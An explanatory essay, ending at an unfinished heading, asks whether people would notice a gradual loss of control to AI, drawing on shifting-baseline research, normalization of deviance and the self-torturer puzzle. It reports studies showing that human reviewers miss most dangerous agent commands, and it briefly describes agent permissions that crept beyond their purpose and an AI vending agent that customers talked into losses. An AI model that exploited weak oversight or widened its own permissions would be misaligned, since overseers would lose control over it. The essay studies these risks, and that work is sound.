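# Would People Notice a Gradual Loss of Control to AI? Shifting Baselines and Reliance on AI Reports

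## What gradual disempowerment is and what noticing it would involve

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over work and decisions that once needed people. It differs from the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system seizes control quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which gave the idea its name, argues that people could lose influence permanently without a sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system scheming to take over. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing whatever worked better or cost less.

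Suppose a town treasurer and four clerks have drafted the annual budget for decades, and the councillors have argued over it line by line before passing it. Then the council buys an AI system that drafts the budget from the town's accounts. The first draft is good, and the councillors approve it, then approve the next one too. Fifteen years later, the treasurer and clerks have retired, nobody has replaced them, and the council has never voted down one of the system's drafts. It is not obvious whether the council still controls the town's money, and that uncertainty is most of what makes gradual disempowerment hard to notice.

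### Why societal systems serve people at all

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole societal systems, and they hold that economies, states and cultures are currently fairly well aligned. People maintain this alignment partly through explicit acts such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. It also has implicit support, because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought and so have to keep many people fed, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit support may well be more important than the explicit acts, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

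The economy has depended on people as both workers and consumers. Workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even harsh governments a reason to build schools. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Ideas and customs have depended on people to keep them going, so a custom that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them.

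If AI does the work instead, the implicit support disappears and the explicit support weakens with it. A strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with software. Elections can continue, but a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes loses less by ignoring them. Competition makes it hard to hold out, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from other states. The town's clerks never had a vote on the budget, but the council could not produce one without them, and a clerk who thought it cruel to close the library could object, delay the work or tell the newspaper. That restraint disappeared when the clerks left, although no councillor ever voted to remove it.

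The thesis depends heavily on how much the implicit support matters. The nearest historical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", a country that relies on oil or similar income and needs its citizens less. Citizens tend to have less control over such governments. The comparison is loose, because rentier states still staff their police and ministries with people, which makes them a mild version of what the thesis describes. Norway also became rich on oil and remained a democracy.

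### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. This could happen, for example, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the law has become too complicated for anyone to follow without help.

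Relative disempowerment can look like prosperity because the usual measures of prosperity record how much people have, while influence depends more on their share. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 60% to 12%. Their income would double, from 60 units to 120. Household surveys would show people better off than ever, even though 88% of the economy would be driven by something other than what they earn and spend. These figures are illustrative, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which fast growth masks the shift of economic power. Income might still reach people through shares they own or payments from the state.

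*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same pattern in culture and government. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art, and reach more people with it, than they could before, yet they are marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in that position. In government, an AI-run administration might deliver lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Oversight boards would still meet and politicians would still take the formal decisions, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means.

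Absolute disempowerment would be hard to overlook, since nobody needs a historical baseline to notice hunger. The question is therefore whether people would recognize the relative stage while they could still reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as an existential outcome only when people have permanently lost both their influence and any realistic way of restoring it, and allows that this could happen amid material comfort.

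### What the thesis says about noticing

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because pressures on one system spill over into the others. Voters might try to use the state to protect human wages, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profit on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. If they succeed, they have more to spend the next time. A remedy can also shift the problem to another system. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens stop funding the government and start depending on it, which gives the government new power over them.

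This argument is fairly persuasive about why people might fail to stop the process, but much less so about why they would fail to notice it. People notice corporate lobbying all the time and complain about it, often to no effect. Only the claim that AI could give companies and governments more influence over people's beliefs, including their beliefs about their own position, helps explain why people might not notice.

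Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" by which to judge alignment, though they suggest some indicators, such as AI's share of GDP. The town council, for example, could compare its budget with the neighboring town's, but the neighbors may use the same software. It could ask residents whether the budget reflects what they want, but what they want depends partly on the services they have grown used to and the news they read. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about culture, which shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them.

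*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends this worry to armed forces, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had already ceded their authority. This is a prediction, and the evidence for or against it has to come from what is known about how people judge slow change.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described much of this six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), but with a different mechanism. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping the voter work out what is true. Machine learning is large-scale trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on the others. Reported crime,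 for example, would fall whether or not actual crime did. The appearance of prosperity is also easy to measure, so on his account the reassuring figures are among the things the system optimizes for. This is a stronger claim than that of Kulveit and colleagues, who describe growth as hiding the loss only incidentally.

Christiano also thought there might never be a distinct moment when a consensus formed that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would vaguely sense the problem and support reforms, most of them badly aimed. Educated elites would be unsure, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the early stages would look a lot like ordinary lobbying. So in his version people notice the change, but they lack an agreed account of it and later lose the power to do anything about it.

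Slowness can explain a failure to notice only if this phase lasts long enough, and it may not. In the discussion under his post, Christiano conceded that the phase might look quite brief to an onlooker, with an outright takeover by machines perhaps a year or so after things went wrong. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman doubted that the phase could last at all. He argued that people who still had reasonably aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose nearly everything else. If he is right, there would be no time for forgetting between generations, and only quicker kinds of habituation would matter.

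*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe of the takeover stories with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, security breaches and lost jobs, wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor. The harms are visible, and specialists may document every one of them in their own fields without anyone seeing the combined effect. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, people at first take the security breaches for isolated incidents, and partial recoveries give them grounds for optimism while the overall trend is downward. The accumulative story ends in a crash that everyone would notice, though too late, whereas the version of Kulveit and colleagues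 need not include a crash at all.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, surveys the problem in *Gradual disempowerment* and reports disagreement about how serious the risk is and how it relates to other worries about alignment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power.

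### Four things that "noticing" can mean

The claim that people would notice may mean that they would register a change, see it as a loss of control, mind it, or be able to do something about it. The town council could meet any one of these conditions without meeting all of them.

A councillor can notice a change just by reading the records of old meetings. She might find that budget debates used to fill three evenings and now take twenty minutes. But she cannot learn from the records what the change means, since the debates may be short because the drafts are good.

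To notice a loss of control, the councillor needs to distinguish it from ordinary delegation, since councils have always left drafting to other people. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation by itself is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. She would have to find out whether the town still has these, and that takes much more work than reading minutes.

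Suppose she does learn that the town could not take the work back. She may not mind, because the services are good and she has her evenings free. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that a culture produced and filtered largely by AI would not be obviously bad in itself. If she understands what she has given up and thinks the benefits are worth it, she has not failed to notice anything and should not be counted as deceived.

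If she does mind, and persuades her colleagues, the council can vote no. But the town has no treasurer or clerks, the law requires a budget by the end of June, and the only other draft available in time comes from the same system. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a large-scale version in which people gradually become unable to roll the changes back because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AIs, opposes it.

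Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make similar distinctions using ideas from engineering. They argue that anything that stays in control must repeatedly sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene, and that each of these functions can fail while the others still work. AI systems that choose what people see online can damage sensing. A company that cuts staff because it mistakenly believes AI can replace them damages its own ability to intervene.

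A poll in which most people say they are worried about AI shows that they mind something, but not that they could tell whether a veto still works. The vague public unease in Christiano's account is similar, since people feel it well before they have any clear idea of what has been lost.

### Why control is hard to observe

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people do not control the sunrise, even though they want the sun to rise and it always does. Similarly, if the town would get sensible budgets whatever the council wanted, the council's satisfaction with them is not evidence of its control.

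The definition also makes control an ability, and an ability concerns what would happen if somebody tried. Take two councils with the same record of fifteen drafts and fifteen approvals. If the first council voted no, its staff would write a different budget within a month. If the second voted no, there would be a few weeks of legal confusion and then much the same draft again. Their minutes are identical. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only so far as it is more probable under the one than under the other, so what matters here is the ratio

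P(15 approvals | the veto works) / P(15 approvals | the veto is dead).

When councillors approve drafts because they like them, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too. Fifteen more approvals would add almost no evidence. Any count of how often a human signed off on an AI system's decision has the same defect.

This is a reason to avoid alarm as well as complacency. A veto can be most effective when nobody uses it. A treasurer who knows that the council will never close the library leaves the closure out of her draft. Fifteen unanimous votes therefore don't by themselves show that the council is a rubber stamp.

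Control also comes in levels, as Chin and colleagues stress, and particular people or institutions hold it. The council might lose control of individual budget lines but still set the tax rate, and the mayor might keep a power that the council has lost. Whether the town has lost control may therefore have no single answer, which gives people who sense that something is wrong another point to disagree about.

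An unused ability can decay without any sign in the record of decisions. There may be signs elsewhere, such as the treasurer's empty office or a ledger that no employee can read, but somebody has to look for them. Otherwise, people discover the loss when they need the ability. Christiano's example is a military leader who issues an order and finds that it is ignored. The leader panics and responds at once, but the response has to pass through the same automated institutions as the order did.

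## How a moving baseline hides a steady trend

People judge a change against what they regard as normal, and that changes too. If a town council spends twenty minutes on its budget this year, a councillor who remembers spending twenty-five last year won't be worried. She would be more worried if she compared it with the three evenings the council spent fifteen years ago, but she has no particular reason to do so unless somebody shows her the old records. A baseline that keeps following the present can hide even a very large loss if the loss is slow and steady. How slow it has to be depends on how quickly people adjust, and the best evidence about that comes from research on the weather.

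### Creeping normality and normalization of deviance

In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond used the term "creeping normality" for people's acceptance of a large change that comes in small steps, when they would have objected to it all at once. He used the idea to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees. On his account, the forest shrank over decades, so no single year's felling seemed to threaten the whole forest. Archaeologists have disputed much of this history, so Easter Island illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

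The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case. On earlier flights, engineers had found and openly documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. But every shuttle came back, and people at NASA gradually took this as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and anyone who wanted a delay now had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when previously someone had to prove it was safe. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart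 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

In creeping normality people don't notice the change, whereas in normalization of deviance they notice it, measure it and report it, but no longer see it as breaking a rule. Both could happen in the town. A budget debate that shrinks by a few minutes a year is creeping normality, because no rule says how long the debate must last. But suppose a rule requires a clerk to check every figure in the AI system's draft. One busy June she checks only half of them and nothing goes wrong, and a few years later everybody takes checking to mean checking half. Anyone who read the old minutes could see that the debates had become shorter. Records would help much less with the clerk's checks, since NASA had good records of its O-ring problems and still came to accept them.

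Barkett and colleagues also discuss MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. It began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing expanded its authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after MCAS acted on faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how normalization works, not how often it ends in failure. Organizations also relax rules that were too strict to begin with, and when that goes well, there is no inquiry to document it.

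Writers on slow change often tell a false story about a frog that sits in gradually heated water until it boils. Real frogs try to get out when the water becomes too warm. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) call the story apocryphal but use it to name something people do.

### A simple model

Suppose somebody could score the town's control over its own budget on an index that starts at 100. Let x be the index this year and b the baseline, meaning the level that people regard as normal. Each year the baseline moves a fraction α of the way towards the level that people have just experienced:

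b(next year) = b + α(x − b)

If α is 0, the baseline never moves. If α is 1, people compare each year only with the year before.

Now let the index fall by v points every year. What people feel is the gap between the baseline and the present, g = b − x, and it changes like this:

g(next year) = (1 − α)g + v

Each year, the decline adds v to the gap g, and adjustment removes a fraction α of it. The gap stops growing when αg = v, so it settles at v/α.

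Suppose the index falls by 2 points a year, α is 0.4, and people notice a change only when the gap reaches a detection threshold of 8 points.

| Year | Control index | Moving baseline | Gap people feel | Gap from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 96 | 99.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 94 | 97.9 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 92 | 96.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 80 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 40 |

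The gap that people feel settles at 2/0.4 = 5 points and never reaches the threshold, even though the town loses 40 points in 20 years. Someone who still compared the present with year 0 would notice the decline in year 4.

People never notice a steady decline if v is smaller than α times the threshold. Here that product is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points a year. At 3 points a year, the town could lose 60 points in 20 years without anyone noticing, but at 4 points a year, people would notice in year 4.

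The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If people adjusted half as fast, with an α of 0.2, the gap would approach 10 and they would notice in year 8, after losing 16 points. The model shows that a steady loss could stay hidden forever, depending on how fast people adjust and how small a change they can detect. Experiments would have to measure both.

### When the model fails

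In the model, the decline is smooth. Suppose the town instead loses the same 40 points over 20 years in four drops of 10, five years apart. Each drop opens a gap of at least 10, so people notice all four. But they have little time to act, because a year after the first drop the gap is down to 6. A single bad year can also make people notice a steady decline. Once the gap has settled at 5, a year with a loss of 5 points instead of 2 brings it up to the threshold.

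Written records are a stronger exception to the model, because a number on paper does not adjust. Differences between people are also a partial exception. If one retired treasurer adjusts at half the usual speed, she will notice in year 8 and can tell everyone else, though they may dismiss her as old-fashioned.

The people in the model also never learn from their repeated surprises. Every year, the town's control turns out 5 points lower than they regard as normal, and they draw no conclusion from this. A councillor who kept a tally of her own surprises would discover the trend even without old records. The model fits people who react to each year separately, which is probably how most people treat most things, but it does not fit someone who looks for patterns across years, as a statistician would.

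The model's most generous assumption is that people can see the index. The council's record of approvals would not show the index, so the real gap could be far above 8 without anyone noticing. The model also leaves out newcomers who never knew the earlier state, and it does not explain cases in which people see every step clearly and still accept it.

### How fast unusual weather becomes ordinary

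Moore and colleagues estimated how quickly a real baseline moves. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of weather words to find the ones about weather. For each county and week of the year, they used the 1981–1990 average temperature as a reference. Some counties had since had years of unusual temperatures in a given week and others had not, so the researchers could test whether people commented less on the same departure from the reference when they were already used to it.

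In the coldest quarter of the sample, people at first posted more about the weather when a week was 3°C colder than the reference, but they stopped doing so where such cold had returned for more than five years in a row. The increase in posts seemed to fade even faster in hot and humid weather, although that estimate is less precise.

People might stop commenting on unusual cold because they have adapted and it no longer bothers them. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. After five to ten years of unusual cold, it still lowered people's mood, even though they had stopped remarking on it.

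The estimated baseline is a weighted average of the temperatures between two and eight years ago:

baseline(year y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8)

The weights add up to 1, and weather from two to four years earlier counts most. Moore and colleagues applied this baseline to 40 simulations of the US climate in the 21st century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming is very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but it stays only slightly above zero relative to the moving one. On average, the weather would seem cooler than normal in 26% of years.

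The arithmetic is much the same as in the town. Under a steady trend, the gap equals the yearly change multiplied by the average age of the experience that makes up the baseline. In the town, an α of 0.4 gives an average age of 1/0.4 = 2.5 years. If the average age for weather is four years and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, the gap would be only 0.2°C, and ordinary variation between years would easily hide it. But with an average age of four years, the town's decline of 2 points a year would produce a gap of 8 and just reach the threshold. So the weather study supports the general shape of the model but not the numbers in the worked example.

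A count of posts reflects what people think is worth saying, which may differ from what they notice. Someone in the sixth cold March may know that it is cold but see no point in mentioning it. This difference may not matter much for public decisions, since a problem that nobody mentions rarely gets onto an agenda. Moore and colleagues add that their results concern average temperatures, and that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

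The form of a record also affects how much change people see in it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people that compared continuous data, such as average winter temperatures, with yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, participants saw one of the two records for a fictional town, with data generated so that both trends were equally strong. Those who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more. They even thought that its temperature had changed more, although they had not seen the temperatures. The result was similar with data from real lakes.

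The difference in perceived impact was moderate, at 0.40 standard deviations. A random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group roughly 61% of the time. The lake group's ratings were plausibly higher because a row of winters when the lake froze, followed by a row when it didn't, looks like a sudden break, and a moving baseline is bad at hiding sudden breaks. The town could keep a similar yes-or-no record of whether the council changed anything in each year's draft. A long row of noes might get people's attention, but it would not show whether the veto still worked.

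### Misconduct and stretching concepts

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seems to bear most directly on gradual versus sudden change, but unfortunately nobody should rely on it. The experiment showed 76 people photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with someone else's estimate of the amount, which they could approve or reject. Approving paid 4% of the estimate, so inflated estimates paid more, but there was a 10% chance of a check and a $5 penalty if the estimate was badly off. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

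In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. Participants then made their own estimates of the money. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which looked like evidence that the slow increase had distorted people's perception as well as what they were willing to sign.

Max Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper in February 2025. He wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint work, that he no longer stands by its claims because a direct replication of a representative study, which he took part in, had not confirmed the original result. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. People should stop citing the penny jars as proof that gradual misconduct escapes notice.

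Research on people's own misconduct does not fill the gap, because its results conflict. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that small transgressions lead to larger ones. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly than when participants had worked up to it. Both papers also study people's own behavior, so they provide little evidence about what people notice in others.

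Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people's standards can also move when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In similar experiments, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when students were warned that blue dots would become less common, or were told to be consistent and offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent.

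In six of the seven studies by Levari and colleagues, something was made rarer and people's concept of it expanded. The usual argument about AI depends on the opposite effect, in which handing decisions to AI systems becomes so common that each new case seems less like a loss of control. The only direct support for that effect is one study of 22 students, in which blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the dots shown and the students' concept of blue shrank. Levari and colleagues didn't test this direction with faces or ethics.

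The better-tested direction may also apply, because real decisions about the budget become rarer on the town council. If councillors respond as the students did, their concept of a decision should expand until it includes nodding through a draft after twenty minutes. This would hide the loss just as effectively. It is a guess, though, because judging colored dots is very different from deciding a municipal budget.

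People's standards can shift after a sudden change as well as a slow one. Levari and colleagues made blue dots rarer for 37 students, either gradually or all at once, and found no significant difference in how far the students' concept of blue moved. The study was too small to show that speed never matters.

### Does control behave like the weather?

The finding most likely to carry over to loss of control to AI is that people build their baseline from the last few years, since there is no obvious reason this would be specific to temperature. But loss of control is harder to notice than a cold week, because residents can't feel whether their council is still able to write its own budget. In the weather study, people's bad mood remained after they stopped commenting, but residents of a town that is losing control while its services improve might not even feel that.

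In another respect, control should be easier to track than temperature. People tend to lose it through identifiable events, such as a contract or a dismissal, which are easier to notice than a slightly warmer March. These events also give some people a grievance. The treasurer who loses her job has good reason to tell the newspaper what the council can no longer do.

Speed may matter more than either of these. A baseline that lags by a few years hides changes that take much longer than that, and AI may not spread that slowly. Christiano thought the gradual phase might last only about a year. If the town lost 40 points in two years, the gap would reach 20 in the first year and everyone would notice.

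But people may adjust to a tool much faster than to a climate, because a programmer may approve an AI agent's requests a hundred times in a day, while the third week of March comes once a year. If a year of daily use resets the baseline completely, α is 1, and with a threshold of 8 points people would miss any decline slower than 8 points a year.

### People who supervise AI agents

There is now some direct evidence on people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Like the council's unanimous votes, this approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are safe.

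To separate careful users from careless ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of human approval, so it had an interest in showing that human review was weak. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Even so, 13.6% is so low that only a large correction would make it reassuring.

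This is a different failure from the one in the model. The dangerous command was just as far from normal after 50 requests as after five, so a moving baseline cannot explain why fewer testers caught it after 50. The result looks more like a rise in the detection threshold. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe many earlier studies, mostly of visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. That is the opposite of what happened with the blue dots, but watching for one bad command among many good ones is probably closer to visual search. If the threshold rises while the baseline falls, the two effects add up.

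The same users pay closer attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic study suggests that some of the apparent carelessness is a change in how users supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Someone who stops approving each step and starts watching for trouble may have as much control as before, or more.

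Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that good oversight requires, such as critical judgment and practiced skill. If so, the threshold would keep rising from year to year rather than resetting after each workday. The tester experiment does not show whether this happens, because it followed people for only one session.

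Meanwhile, the agents' own role can expand. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents with AI agents, includes a category for permissions that users gave for one purpose and that gradually came to cover others. It also describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept talking it into lower prices and free goods, and it bought items including a live fish. No single conversation seemed enough to ruin the business, but it went broke. The people involved could hardly miss the losses, because a bank balance is a fixed baseline. A collection of incidents consists of cases that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many permissions have expanded unnoticed.

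Whole companies may drift in the same way. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry that nobody will care about the weakness without a headline-grabbing disaster. Barkett and colleagues make the broader case that each generation of AI models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. NASA had a mature standard to depart from, but AI developers have hardly any, so their baseline is current industry practice and moves whenever that practice changes.

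Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. A company that loosens its safety policy may have got used to the risk, or it may have learned that the old rule was pointless. To tell the difference, they suggest examining the successive versions of these policies that companies have published. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's new model, if they are normalizing.

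## Why each step can be reasonable and the sum not

A town could lose control of its budget even if nobody's baseline moved. Suppose a councillor uses old minutes to compare every proposal with how the council worked fifteen years ago. She could still vote for each transfer of work to the AI system, because each one saves money and leaves the council with nearly as much say as it had before that transfer. Philosophers have studied choices of this kind for decades, mostly through a hypothetical case about pain and money.

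### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down. The current rises so little each time that he can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, so each week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial, because he would be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

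He is not deceived about how the settings feel. Each week begins with a trial in which he can compare any settings he likes, so he can find out in the first week what 1,000 feels like and remind himself in the last week what 0 felt like.

But his preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, which means someone who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. By that standard the man is irrational, but it is hard to say which of his thousand small preferences he should give up.

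Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that the increases in pain don't have to be imperceptible. Most people would accept a slight increase in pain for $100,000, and most would refuse lifelong agony for any amount of money. The puzzle is therefore relevant to delegation, where the people involved can usually see each step.

### The same bargain in a ministry

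Suppose a ministry buys roads, medicines and computers, and its officials make 200 kinds of decision, from checking that a bid is complete to choosing the winner. Every month the ministry hands one kind of decision to an AI system, and each handover saves €100,000 a year. After nearly 17 years, it has handed over all 200 and is saving €20 million a year. By then nobody on the staff can judge a bid or explain the ministry's purchases, and the minister would gladly give up the savings to change that.

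*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control eroding through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. Such decisions can bring real gains, including in safety. In the experiment where Anthropic's human testers missed most of the dangerous commands, the automated check that replaced human approval blocked 89% of them. Anyone who opposed that change on safety grounds would have had to argue against a large measured improvement.

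Unlike Quinn's man, the ministry can reverse its delegation, at least for the first few years, by rehiring people who remember how to do the work. But it can't try delegating everything for a weekend, as he can try setting 200, so it has to predict what complete delegation would be like.

### Is every step a gain?

The case for handing over everything is short:

1. Every handover leaves the ministry better off than it was just before.
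2. No single handover takes the ministry from being in control to not being in control.
3. So the ministry should make every handover.

The conclusion is wrong if the minister would pay to undo the result. To test the first premise, suppose that every position the ministry can be in has a value V, which counts both the savings and the loss of control. V(0) is the value before any handovers and V(200) the value after all of them. Then

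V(200) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(200) − V(199)]

If the end is worse than the beginning, the left side is negative, so at least one bracket is too. This means at least one handover was a loss, so the first premise is false.

It may be very hard to identify which handover was the mistake. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Elson assigns arbitrary numbers to the self-torturer's choices. Each turn of the dial earns him money worth 5 units, and the pain at setting n makes him about 1.333ⁿ units worse off. His best stopping point is setting 10. The tenth turn leaves him about 0.7 units better off and the eleventh about 0.8 units worse off, so the last good turn and the first bad one are almost the same. By setting 16 he is worse off than if he had never started.

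The ministry's accountants would have even more trouble finding the turning point, because the accounts record the €100,000 but not the loss of control. Every handover therefore looks like a gain in the accounts, even when the loss of control outweighs the money.

### Does any step cross a line?

The second premise belongs to the sorites paradox, which philosophers usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to create a heap, so by this reasoning a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) gives conditions for such a puzzle: the cases form an ordered series, neighboring cases differ very little, and the word is true of the first case and false of the last. "In control" seems to meet these conditions. The ministry is in control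 before any handovers and has lost control after 200, but no single handover seems to make the difference.

Most philosophers of vagueness think the second premise must be false, though they disagree about why. On the epistemic theory, the ministry loses control at an exact handover, say the 137th, but nobody can find out which one it is. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making "in control" precise. Under each precise definition, the ministry loses control at some handover, so it is true that some handover ends its control. But that handover differs between definitions, so it is not true of any particular handover that it does.

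Delia Graff Fara defended a version of the epistemic theory in which the line moves with the speaker's interests, so it is never at the case the speaker is considering. If Fara was right, an auditor who examined any one handover, such as the 90th, would correctly find that it crossed no line.

A dispute about Albania shows how vague the phrase "in control" is. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that decisions on public tenders would pass from the ministries to Diella, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, described the plan as gradual and the expected gain as substantial, since powerful people and criminal networks had long manipulated the tenders. In November 2026 Rama was aiming for procurement entirely through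 AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. But in the government's own account that month, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology supports every link in the process while humans still make the decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the AI system ranks the bids and an official signs the result. The phrase "in control" doesn't settle whether the official has then decided anything.

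Handovers differ from one another more than grains of wheat do, though, so the second premise is weaker in practice than in the paradox. Sienicki and Sienicki put human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't help much by itself because somebody still has to decide how low is too low. They also ask whether people can still revise the arrangements, and by that test dismissing the last official who can judge a bid matters far more than automating another form. An observer has a fair chance of noticing a step like that. But this test is vague too, since a ministry that could rebuild its staff in a year can clearly still revise the arrangements, while one that would need thirty years may not be able to.

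### Permitting each step and forbidding the whole

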